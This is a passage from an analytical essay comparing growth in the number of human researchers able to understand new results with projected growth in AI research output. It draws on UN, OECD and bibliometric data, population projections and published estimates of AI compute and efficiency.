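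Broader categories of expert give much larger numbers. The OECD (2026), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, puts science, engineering and computing professionals at about 7 percent of all workers. Everyone who works on R&D, including technicians and support staff, makes up almost 1.6 percent, and researchers alone make up 1.1 percent. The 7 percent figure therefore gives more than six times as many experts as counting only researchers. Researchers are the best starting point, because most programmers and laboratory technicians don't need to follow new results in a specialty.

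Surveys count researchers either by headcount or in full-time equivalents, which count two half-time researchers as one. If the average researcher spent two-thirds of their working hours on research, 12 million full-time equivalents would be 18 million people. Either figure works in the formula, as long as h is defined on the same basis. Multiplying 18 million people by the hours a full-time researcher could give would overstate study capacity by half.

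Full-time equivalents are better for adding up hours, but a headcount is better for checking whether enough people understand a result. Two half-time specialists can catch each other's misreadings, while one full-time specialist has nobody to catch theirs.

### Official counts since 2007

UNESCO collects the national surveys. According to CONAHEC's *Report Shows Global Disparities in Where Researchers Work*, which summarizes UNESCO's 2015 science report, there were 7.8 million researchers in 2013, 21 percent more than in 2007. That is growth of 3.2 percent a year. Science|Business (2021) gives the next report's figure as 8.8 million in 2018, up 13.7 percent in four years, or 3.3 percent a year.

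The newest worldwide figures show faster growth. According to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, the number of researchers grew by 4.4 percent a year from 2015 to 2023. In full-time equivalents, it rose from 1,141 to 1,486 per million inhabitants. Multiplying by world populations of about 7.4 and 8.1 billion gives 8.4 million researchers in 2015 and 12.0 million in 2023. At 4.4 percent a year the number doubles every 16 years, compared with about 22 years at 3.2 percent.

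A growth rate should come from a single edition of the data. Joining the reports into one series gives an increase from 8.8 million researchers in 2018 to 12.0 million in 2023, or 6.4 percent a year, but much of that comes from revisions to the data. The report with the 8.8 million figure implies 7.7 million researchers in 2014, fewer than the 7.8 million that UNESCO had already reported for 2013, while the newest series has 8.4 million in 2015. Revisions can also be small. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2025* gave 1,137 researchers per million for 2015 and growth of 4.3 percent a year to 2022.

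Rounding can affect an estimate of growth more than revisions to the data do. The OECD reports that researchers rose from 0.8 to 1.1 percent of employment in its average member country between 2015 and 2024. Their share therefore grew by 3.6 percent a year, but because the figures are rounded to one decimal place, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.4 to 4.9 percent.

If the number of researchers kept growing by 4.4 percent a year after 2023, it would reach about 13.7 million in 2026. Growth may not have continued everywhere. *The U.S. lost 20,000 scientific research jobs last year* (Gresser, 2026) describes a decline in the United States during 2025. A loss of 20,000 is small next to worldwide growth of about half a million a year, but it is a reason to treat 13.7 million as a projection.

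These disagreements matter less the faster machine output grows. If output doubles every year, the understood share halves in 1.05 years when the number of experts grows by 3.2 percent a year and in 1.07 years when it grows by 4.4 percent, a difference of about a week. If output grows by only 5 percent a year, the share halves in 40 years at the lower rate and 121 years at the higher one. An analyst who expects rapid growth in output can therefore use either rate.

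### Which countries supplied the growth

Between 2015 and 2023, East and Southeast Asia's share of the world's researchers rose from 37.3 to 41.2 percent, while the share in Europe and Northern America fell from 46.1 to 41.0 percent. The world total grew by about 41 percent, so these shares imply that East and Southeast Asia accounted for half of the additional researchers, Europe and Northern America for 29 percent, and the rest of the world for 21 percent.

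China accounted for much of Asia's contribution. It had 19.1 percent of the world's researchers in 2013, or about 1.5 million. Trading Economics' *China* (2026), which relays World Bank data, gives 1,849 per million people in 2022, or about 2.6 million. The increase of 1.1 million is roughly 30 percent of the world's growth over those nine years. This estimate is loose because it combines figures from different editions, and Bournemouth University mentions an earlier downward adjustment to China's figures. Only 42 percent of China's R&D staff count as researchers, against an average of 68 percent across the OECD and EU, so China's share of the world total would be larger if the count included all R&D staff.

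Some countries lost researchers between 2007 and 2013, even though the world total grew by 21 percent. Japan's share of the total fell from 10.7 to 8.5 percent and Russia's from 7.3 to 5.7 percent, so Japan ended the period with about 4 percent fewer researchers and Russia with 5 or 6 percent fewer.

UN News' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* mentions growth in both spending and scientists from 2014 to 2018, then attributes 63 percent of "this increase" to the United States and China. That figure sometimes appears in discussions of the number of experts, but Science|Business makes clear that it refers to spending.

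The Chinese figures also show how much the official count of researchers differs from a count of experts. China added about 120,000 researchers a year on average between 2013 and 2022. Its universities awarded 53,000 science and engineering doctorates in 2022, according to NSF's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026*. Even if all of these graduates had gone into research, they would have made up less than half of the yearly increase. Some of the other new researchers had doctorates from abroad or in other fields, and a person can become an expert without a doctorate, but many probably could not judge a result at the edge of a specialty.

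### The longer record of publications

The worldwide series on researchers begins only in 1996, so estimates for earlier periods rely on the number of publications. This is reasonable if papers per researcher stay about the same, and Fanelli and Larivière found no increase in that rate over the twentieth century after adjusting for co-authors.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, made the best-known early estimate of how fast science grows. According to *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014), he used the references in the 1961 edition of the Science Citation Index and the papers in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*. He concluded that science grows exponentially and doubles every 10 to 15 years, or 4.7 to 7.2 percent a year.

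Bornmann and Mutz then obtained two different rates from one database, the Web of Science. The number of publications it listed grew by about 3 percent a year from 1980 to 2012. When they counted the works those publications cited, by the year each work appeared, they found growth of 8 to 9 percent a year since the period between the world wars. They think the database covered only a small part of the literature, and that cited references exaggerate growth because scientists cite older work less. The two rates cover different periods, but the gap between them is still large. Over 33 years, a total grows 2.7-fold at 3 percent a year and almost 13-fold at 8 percent.

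In a second article, *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined data up to 2018 from the Web of Science, Scopus, Microsoft Academic and Dimensions to avoid depending on one database. For each database, they took the logarithm of the cumulative number of publications, which turns steady exponential growth into a straight line. They then fitted a line whose slope could change, and estimated from the data when those changes occurred. Each database could have its own starting level and slope around the common line. They filled in missing early years with estimates based on the other databases.

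A single slope gave growth of 4.10 percent a year, or a doubling every 17.3 years. Several slopes fitted much better:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

Adding a fifth segment for the Second World War barely improved the fit. The researchers link the fast growth of the nineteenth century to the Industrial Revolution and the slower growth afterward to depressions and the world wars, but they didn't test these explanations. In the postwar period, physical and technical sciences grew by 5.51 percent a year and life sciences by 4.79 percent.

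The 5.08 percent growth rate is the most useful figure to compare with growth in the number of experts, since the 4.10 percent rate averages over three centuries. But the 5.08 percent rate describes the accumulated total of papers, which responds slowly to changes in yearly output. If the number of new papers per year had stopped growing in 2018, the total would still have risen by 4.8 percent the following year. The number of papers per year is a better measure of whether output has recently sped up or slowed down.

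### Why the number of authors can mislead

Another way to count experts is to count the people who publish. In *A Century of Science*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2017) analyzed 89 million papers from 1900 to 2015 and found that the number of authors doubled every 11 years (6.5 percent a year), while the number of papers doubled every 12 (5.9 percent a year). Because the number of authors grew slightly faster, the number of papers divided by the number of authors fell by about half over the 115 years.

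The 6.5 percent figure is the growth rate of authors, which people often mistake for the growth rate of experts. Dong and colleagues also found that the average number of authors per paper tripled, and some of the added authors may be people whom earlier scientists would have thanked in a footnote. Suppose a field has 100 experts who each publish with one assistant, making 200 authors. If each expert publishes with three assistants 20 years later, the field has 400 authors but still only 100 experts. The number of authors has grown by 3.5 percent a year, which would look plausible as a growth rate for experts.

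Databases can produce the same illusion. When a database adds journals it had left out, people who had been publishing in them for years appear as new authors. A database that doubled its coverage of a field over 20 years could show growth of 3.5 percent a year without anyone having entered the field.

Dong and colleagues also found that 40 to 50 percent of new authors never published again after their first year. Counting these people inflates the number of experts, but not the growth rate if their share stays constant. Shorter careers do affect the growth rate, and Dong and colleagues report that average careers shortened in the second half of the century. Part of that decline may be an artifact, since many people who started publishing in the 1990s or later were still active when the data ended in 2015.

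An analyst can detect these problems by repeating the count under stricter rules, such as using only journals that the database covered throughout the period, or including only people who published in at least three of the past five years. If growth falls sharply under either rule, the original figure was measuring something other than experts. A rise in authors per paper is another warning sign, though larger teams can also include more real experts.

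### From all researchers to one specialty

Suppose an AI system proves a new theorem in analytic number theory, which uses methods from calculus to study prime numbers. Almost none of the world's 12 million researchers could follow the proof. Official surveys don't show how many could, because they divide research into six broad fields and group mathematics with physics, chemistry and biology under natural sciences. To estimate the number, an analyst needs a database of mathematical papers and the judgment of specialists.

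The table below shows the steps. Only the total for all researchers comes from worldwide data. The other rows are based on assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Group | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 12,000,000 | UN figures for 2023, in full-time equivalents |
| Authors of a number theory paper in the past five years | 10,000 | Assumed; a subject database would give the figure |
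| Those likely to publish again | 8,200 | Assumes 4,000 newcomers, 45 percent of whom stop |
| Those in analytic number theory | 2,000 | Assumes about one in four |
| Those who could follow this proof within days | 200 | Assumes one in ten |

The 45 percent figure is the middle of the range that Dong and colleagues reported for all of science, and it may not fit number theory. It also applies only to newcomers, so cutting the full count of 10,000 authors by nearly half would leave out many people who have published for decades.

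The last step is the most uncertain, since no database records who could follow a given proof. An analyst could ask two specialists to independently list everyone they would trust to referee it. Suppose one lists 60 people and the other 50, with 15 names in common. The second specialist has named a quarter of the people on the first list. If that specialist also named a quarter of all the people who could referee the proof, there are 50 × 4 = 200 of them. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, tagging some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The true number of referees is probably higher than 200, because both specialists are likely to think of the same famous people.

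With the same assumptions as the 100 experts in the earlier example, these 200 people could understand 200 results a year. The 12 million researchers could understand 12 million, but that figure is meaningful only if results are spread across specialties in proportion to the experts. A better formula calculates each specialty separately and then adds them up:

S = Σ min(K<sub>i</sub>, F<sub>i</sub>) / Σ F<sub>i</sub>

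where K<sub>i</sub> is the study capacity of specialty i and F<sub>i</sub> is its output. Suppose two specialties can each study 100 results a year, and machines produce 180 results in one and 20 in the other. Total capacity equals total output, so the simple formula gives 100 percent. But the experts can understand only 100 of the 180 results and all 20 of the others, which makes 60 percent. This matters for AI because companies may concentrate on subjects where a computer can check the answers. If one person works in two specialties, the analyst should divide their hours between them so as not to count the hours twice.

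A small specialty can grow much faster than 4.4 percent a year for a while, because researchers can move into it from neighboring ones. This leaves fewer hours for results in the specialties they left.

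## How many experts there could ever be

A specialty can recruit experts from neighboring specialties, but science as a whole has to recruit from the general population. An analyst can find the resulting limit on N by splitting it into three factors:

N = P × w × i

The number of researchers is N = P × w × i, where P is the world's population, w is the share of people who are of working age (20 to 64), and i is research intensity, the share of working-age people who do research. In 2023, P was about 8.1 billion and w was roughly 58 percent. With 12 million full-time-equivalent researchers, i was about 0.26 percent, or one in 390. Since w and i can't exceed 1, only population growth could keep N growing forever, and the population will probably stop growing this century.

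### Population projections

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that the world's population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent in its estimate a decade earlier. These are still the latest official projections. *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026), published by the campaign group The Overpopulation Project, reports that the UN has postponed the next revision from July 2026 to 2027, partly because of aid cuts.

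The UN's next revision may well be lower. According to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026), China already has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected, and in the UN's scenario for low birth rates, world population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect something close to that scenario, with a peak in 2056 (Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026) of about 9 billion (PLN Pskov, *Рождаемость в мире впервые опустилась ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, 2026). Their main evidence, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), is that fertility has its own downward trend in 219 of 236 countries and hasn't leveled off in any of them. It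 could still level off later, so it seems safest to treat 9 to 10.3 billion as the range for the peak.

The disagreement hardly affects N before the middle of the century, because anyone who becomes an independent researcher at 30 in 2056 was born by 2026. A fall in births lowers P immediately but reduces the number of potential researchers only decades later.

Where people live will affect the number of experts sooner than the size of the world population will. The UN expects the working-age population to grow through 2054 in about 100 countries, but few of them train many researchers. East and Southeast Asia, Europe and Northern America together have 82 percent of the world's researchers, and many countries in these regions already have shrinking populations. China's population may fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to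 grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). With the same share of researchers in its population as in 2022, China would then have 1.2 million researchers instead of 2.6 million. Its working-age population will probably shrink even faster than its total population because people there are getting older on average.

dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* projects that the populations of Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo will double by 2054. But only 9 percent of young people in sub-Saharan Africa are in higher education, compared with around 80 percent in Western Europe and North America, according to The PIE News' *Global HE enrolment reaches 269 million as student mobility triples* (2026). Population growth in sub-Saharan Africa would add many researchers only if education expanded enormously.

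### Why growth in research has to slow down

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, makes the best-known argument that research can't outgrow the population forever. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford, and his subject is living standards. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so in his model income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, A. Researchers add to it at this rate:

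growth rate of A = R<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>

R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work: if it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For A to grow at a steady rate, R<sup>λ</sup> and A<sup>β</sup> must grow equally fast, so A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of R. If a fixed share of people do research, R grows at the same rate as the population, n. Income per person is proportional to A<sup>σ</sup>, where σ measures how much ideas contribute to production, so its growth rate, g, is

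g = σ × (λ/β) × n = γ × n

Long-run income growth equals population growth multiplied by a constant, γ. If γ is one-third and the population grows 1 percent a year, Jones calculates that income grows about 0.3 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent Americans have been used to.

R can grow faster than the population while research intensity rises, but intensity can't rise forever. Jones estimates that intensity has risen by 2 percent a year in the data behind U.S. growth, twice as fast as the labor force. That estimate is weak evidence by itself, because he assumes a value for γ and attributes the remaining growth in ideas to intensity. Worldwide counts provide more direct support. Between 2015 and 2023, researchers per million people rose by 3.4 percent a year and the population by 1.1 percent, so rising intensity accounted for three-quarters of the growth in N.

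If intensity stopped rising today, N would grow by an average of about 0.4 percent a year until the mid-2080s and then start to shrink. But Jones's argument doesn't establish when intensity will level off. He finds that growth in research employment has slowed in the OECD countries, but including China and Russia removes most of the slowdown. He points out that only one or two people in a thousand do research, so the world is a long way from running out of candidates.

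Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, extends the model to a shrinking population. If the number of people falls by 1 percent a year, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling, and income per person levels off 60 to 90 percent above today's. The stock of understood results, U, would do worse, because ideas can outlast the people who had them but U counts only what living people understand. If N and study capacity fell by 1 percent a year and nothing else changed, U would eventually fall at the same rate.

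### Replies to Jones

Better education could partly make up for a fixed number of researchers, but Jones argues that it raises each one's productivity by only a limited amount, because nobody can keep adding years of schooling. For researchers' quality to grow forever, people whose parents knew twice as much would have to learn twice as much per hour, and he sees essentially no evidence for this. *May Human Capital Rescue the Empty Planet?* (Boikos, Bucci and Sequeira, 2022) reworks his model to include human capital and class sizes, so that smaller generations may get more teaching per student. In the formula for study capacity, better training would shorten study time, q, but each improvement would raise capacity only once.

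Another reply is that the number of researchers might keep growing rapidly for a few more decades. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) thought the rise of China, India and other emerging economies might allow this. The number has grown 4.4 percent a year since 2015, which fits that expectation. Birth rates might also recover as the status of women improves, according to research Jones mentions, but a baby boom would take about 30 years to produce any experts.

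The most popular reply now is that AI systems can replace the missing researchers. Jones discusses this possibility, and Macroeconomic Policy Nexus' *Pronatalism as Macroeconomic Policy* suggests thinking of AI policy as "digital pronatalism". This may well work for economic growth, since a useful idea raises incomes whoever finds it. But a successful replacement would make the understood share fall faster, because AI researchers increase output, F, without increasing N, which includes only people.

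### The training delay

UNESCO counted 269 million students in higher education in 2024, compared with about 100 million in 2000. Enrollment grew 4.2 percent a year, about as fast as the number of researchers has grown recently, and it has a similar limit. It already equals 43 percent of the number of people of typical student age. If that age group stayed the same size and enrollment kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 100 percent in about 20 years, with 2.3 times as many students as today. The graduation ratio has grown more slowly, rising from 22 percent in 2013 to 27 percent in 2024, or 1.9 percent a year, according to The PIE News.

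The number of new doctorates each year is small compared with the number of working researchers. China awards 53,000 science and engineering doctorates a year. Doubling that would increase its number of researchers by only about 2 percent a year, even if every additional graduate went into research.

Those additional graduates would also take years to train. Suppose a bachelor's degree takes four years, a doctorate five, and supervised work another three. A school-leaver then needs 12 years to become an independent researcher, and someone who already has a bachelor's degree needs eight.

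If 3 percent of experts leave each year, the field of 100 experts growing by 4 percent a year needs seven new experts in the first year and slightly more each year after that. Suppose universities immediately double the number of doctoral places and keep it at twice the planned level. For the first eight years, the field has the same number of experts as under the old plan. After 18 years, it has 304 instead of 203. The number gets closer to twice what it would have been but never reaches it. If machine output doubled every year, it would be 256 times its starting level before the first additional expert arrived.

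Official statistics can hide this delay because they count graduate students who do R&D as researchers. New doctoral places would therefore raise the official number of researchers almost immediately, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that study capacity had risen too. Counting the students separately would show that they account for nearly all of the early increase.

### Three upper bounds

The bounds below are multiples of the 12 million researchers in 2023. The first assumes that researchers per million people keep increasing by 3.4 percent a year until 2060, when the UN expects a population of 10.0 billion. The second assumes that every country reaches 9,000 researchers per million, roughly South Korea's rate in the early 2020s and among the highest in the world. The third assumes that the labor force stays at about 45 percent of the population and that all of it works in research.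 The second and third use the UN's projected peak population.

| Case | Researchers per million | Population | Researchers | Multiple of N in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend to 2060 | 5,000 | 10.0 billion | 50 million | 4.2 |
| Today's highest intensity everywhere | 9,000 | 10.3 billion | 93 million | 7.7 |
| The whole labor force | 450,000 | 10.3 billion | 4.6 billion | 390 |

The trend has no maximum, so the projected multiple depends on the end year chosen. Continuing the trend to 2084 would give 9.6 times today's number, but intensity would pass South Korea's current rate in about 2078. Nothing in the data shows that the whole world could exceed that rate.

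Jones gets a figure similar to the second bound using a different argument. The United States, Western Europe and Japan have about a seventh of the world's people, and he can easily imagine the number of researchers rising by a factor of 3 or even 7 as other countries develop. If the population peaks at 9 billion, the second bound falls to 6.8 and the third to about 340.

The third case is absurd, since nobody would be left to grow food, and most people have neither the wish nor the aptitude to judge new theorems. It is useful as an upper limit, because no recruitment policy could produce more experts. Even a 390-fold increase in experts would match fewer than nine doublings of machine output.

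### What could change the limits

Science still misses many talented people. Jones cites patent data showing that women made up less than 3 percent of U.S. inventors in 1976 and less than 12 percent in 2016. If women patented as often as men, there would be nearly 1.8 times as many inventors. The gain would be smaller for researchers in general, because more of them are already women. He also cites evidence that contact with inventors in childhood strongly affects who becomes one, and that girls and children from poor neighborhoods have less of this contact than other children with the same math scores.

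Longer careers could add experts without the delay of training new ones. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) recommends investing in health and education so that people can work well past the usual retirement age. If careers lasted 45 years instead of 35, a field that had been constant in size would eventually have 29 percent more experts. A field that had been growing by 4 percent a year would gain only 11 percent, because its older generations are smaller.

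Retraining science, engineering and computing professionals would also be faster than training school-leavers. But most of these professionals already do necessary work, and an experienced engineer might still need years of study to follow new work in topology.

Multiplying these gains by the second bound, which gives a limit of 20 or 30 times today's N, counts the same people twice, because a country would have to find more talent, keep older researchers or retrain professionals to reach 9,000 researchers per million. An analyst can catch this error by calculating the share of the labor force an estimate requires. The second bound already requires 2 percent, and 30 times today's N would require nearly 8 percent.

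Aging would lower the first two bounds. If the working-age share of the population fell from 58 to 50 percent while research intensity stayed the same, N would be 14 percent lower. Rapid expansion could also lower the proportion of researchers who are experts if universities admitted more students without adding enough teachers.

AI might reduce recruitment into research, as Jeannot suggested, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is too limited to tell. The enrollment figures end in 2024 and cover all students, few of whom will ever do research. The U.S. lost 20,000 research jobs in 2025, but budget cuts could have caused that.

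Doctoral applications and admissions, broken down by field, would be better evidence. If AI were the cause, they should fall most in fields where AI does much of the work, including in countries that kept research funding steady. The problem would show up much later in the number of experts. If universities halved the intake in the 100-expert field today, the number of experts would grow as before for eight years. After 18 years there would be 152 experts instead of 203, which is still about half more than today.

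## Estimating the growth of machine output

The number of experts grows by a few percent a year, so the growth gap depends mainly on how fast machine output, F, grows. Published growth rates for AI seldom measure F. Most measure either computing power (how many calculations AI chips can perform) or AI research effort (the number of human researchers it would take to do the AI systems' work). F is a count of results, which can grow much more slowly than either.

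To get from computing power to research effort, an analyst needs to know how much work AI systems do with a given amount of computing power, and what share of computing power goes to research. Let C, V and S be the factors by which computing power, efficiency and the research share grow in a year. Then

growth in effort = C × V × S

growth in results = (C × V × S)<sup>θ</sup>

Doubling the effort doubles the results if the exponent θ is 1, but less than doubles them if θ is below 1. Suppose computing power doubles in a year, efficiency triples and the research share stays the same. Effort then grows sixfold, but with θ = 0.5 results grow only 2.4-fold.

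### An estimate of 25-fold growth

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of growth in AI research effort. It estimates that the computing power available to run AI grows 2.5-fold a year, mainly because the computing power of installed Nvidia chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, a figure that leaves out Google's chips. It also estimates, based on prices, that the number of AI workers of a fixed ability that a given amount of computing power can run grows 10-fold a year. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for a GPT-3.5 model. By early 2025, a model that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04, or 500 times less. Multiplied together, the two growth rates imply that the number of AI workers of a fixed ability could grow 25-fold a year.

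Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 4 percent for people and 2,400 percent for AI, and conclude that AI effort is growing 600 times faster. The growth gap uses logarithmic rates, which are 3.22 for AI and 0.039 for people, so by that measure AI effort is growing about 82 times faster.

The estimate assumes that companies keep the research share constant, so S is 1. It also assumes that they spend all additional computing power on running more copies instead of on longer reasoning per copy, and that they use all progress in training to make models cheaper instead of more capable. Finally, it assumes that twice as many AI workers do twice as much research.

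MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25 is probably too low, because companies could choose to run smarter models. They mention a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. The example also shows why a count of workers is a poor measure of effort, since a million copies of a model may not solve a problem that is too hard for one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes a similar objection to standard growth models, which imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

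The case for V = 10 also has a weakness. Besides citing prices, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that training improves about tenfold a year, counting both larger training runs and better algorithms, and that each doubling roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. An experiment with a simple board game supports the second claim. But they also explain in a footnote that for language models, halving the running cost takes a fourfold gain in training. By that rule, a tenfold gain in training cuts the running cost only by a factor of √10 ≈ 3.2, and effort grows 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold.

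### Testing the factors against newer data

The figure for computing power has held up well. *AI chips*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. It also reports that the installed total has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales continue to grow 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow toward the same rate.

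Growth in raw computing power may understate growth in the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks and depend heavily on memory. Epoch AI also took memory and communication between chips into account and found that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power alone. The figure covers only one year, but it suggests that 2.5 could be too low for C.

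The figure for efficiency looks much too high. Tadepalli uses an estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After they removed the effect of better hardware, the computing power needed to reach that score fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Because the data cover a small set of models between April 2024 and November 2025, Tadepalli combines this estimate with three based on training and gets an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year. One of the three is only 9 percent a year because it leaves out improvements whose benefit depends on building larger models.

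Prices alone suggest far faster progress. Epoch AI reports that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. C already includes better chips, so estimating V from prices counts the gains from chips twice. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the yearly gain in computing power per dollar at 1.35-fold. Removing that gain lowers their V from 10 to 7.4 and their growth in effort from 25-fold to about 18-fold.

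| Factor | 2025 estimate | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (C) | 2.5 | 2.5 to 3.3; 4.6 for running agents |
| Efficiency (V) | 10 | 2.5 to 3.2 without hardware gains |
| Effort, if the research share is constant | 25 | 6 to 15 |

A reasonable central estimate is 8-fold growth (2.5 × 3.2). The later evidence doesn't rule out 25-fold growth, but that would require both efficiency at the top of its range and fast growth in the capacity to run agents.

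The research share, S, could rise or fall. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, but the share used for research and training fell to roughly half in 2025, with the rest serving customers. Part of the research half went to training models and testing ideas for new ones rather than to running AI scientists. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so paying customers may crowd out research.

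On the other hand, the share of the world's computing power that runs AI scientists is probably still small. If it rose from 1 to 10 percent over three years, effort would grow by an additional factor of 2.2 each year. A share can't exceed 100 percent, though, so this kind of growth has to end.

### Converting effort into results

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that it takes ever more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. As MacAskill and Moorhouse summarize it, the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. Each researcher in 2020 therefore contributed about a twentieth as much to that rate as one in 1930.

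MacAskill and Moorhouse use Jones's growth model and follow Bloom and his co-authors in setting λ, which accounts for duplicated work, to 0.75 and β, which accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, to 2.4. This λ means that a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up research only about 30-fold. In the long run, technology's growth rate is λ/β = 0.31 times that of effort, so if effort grew 25-fold a year, technology would improve about 2.7-fold a year.

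The value 0.31 is unsuitable as θ here because Bloom and his co-authors measured what findings contribute to the economy, not how many there are to understand. A paper that raises productivity by a twentieth as much as an older one may take just as long to read. If θ had been 0.31 for papers, a 20-fold increase in researchers would have raised the yearly number of papers about 2.5-fold. Dong and colleagues found that the number doubled every 12 years, which comes to about 180-fold over 90 years. Better database coverage could explain part of the difference, and the two studies don't count the same researchers, but correcting for these seems unlikely to bring 180 down to 2.5.

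θ is probably lower for distinct results than for papers, since Milojević found that the variety of topics grew far more slowly than the number of papers. A range of 0.25 to 1 seems plausible. The table shows the yearly growth in results for several rates of growth in effort.

| θ | Effort grows 5-fold | Effort grows 8-fold | Effort grows 25-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 5 |
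| 0.75 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 11 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 25 |

Diminishing returns might be weaker for AI systems than for human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers is really a decline in average ability, because the most able people go into research first. Copies of an AI system are all equally able, so adding more of them doesn't lower the average.

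But copies of one model may tend to produce the same ideas. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system expanded a network of concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, the system kept adding concepts and finding new connections, but the new concepts no longer got further from the starting point. Running several different models might help, but they often share training data and therefore mistakes.

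An analyst can estimate θ from two years of data. Suppose effort grows 8-fold and specialists reading equally thorough samples from each year conclude that the number of distinct results has doubled. Then θ is ln 2 / ln 8 = 0.33. This estimate would be worth making because θ affects growth in results more than the remaining disagreement about computing power does. With effort growing 8-fold, raising θ from 0.25 to 0.75 increases growth in results from 1.7-fold to 4.8-fold. With θ at 0.5, raising C from 2.5 to 3.3 increases that growth only from 2.8-fold to 3.3-fold.

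### Experiments, patients and instruments

Companies can copy an AI system but not a telescope or a group of patients. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimate how much this limit would slow down biomedical research. They conclude from 20 speed-ups reported in 16 publications that current AI could double the speed of both thinking and laboratory work. They assume that far more advanced AI could speed up thinking 100-fold and laboratory work 25-fold.

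They apply these figures to a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for biological processes, such as cell growth, that nobody can shorten. With current AI, the project takes 19.5 months: 12 of thinking, 4.5 of active laboratory work and 3 of waiting. With the most advanced AI, it takes 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up, and waiting accounts for 83 percent of the time. Even infinitely fast AI could not cut the project below three months. If laboratories reached the tenfold speed-up gradually over ten years, it would add 26 percent a year to their output during that time and no further growth afterwards.

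Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers, who thought even this was too optimistic. Seven thought the 25-fold figure for carrying out experiments was too high. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. Eight people are too few to settle the question, but they were judging projects they had led, which had lasted six years on average.

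The waiting time limits how soon a project finishes, but many projects can run at once. With enough patients and staff, hospitals could run a hundred three-month studies in the same three months. F counts results per year, so it is limited by the number of patients, laboratory places and instruments. Suppose laboratories can run 1,000 experiments a year and their capacity grows by 10 percent annually. If AI systems choose better experiments, so that 80 percent give a new result instead of 20 percent, output rises from 200 to 800 new results a year. After that, output can grow only slightly faster than laboratory capacity, because the success rate can't exceed 100 percent.

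MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI systems could also get more out of existing data, replace some experiments with simulations and eventually run laboratories with robots. They add that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. These are good reasons to think that growth would not stop at current laboratory capacity.

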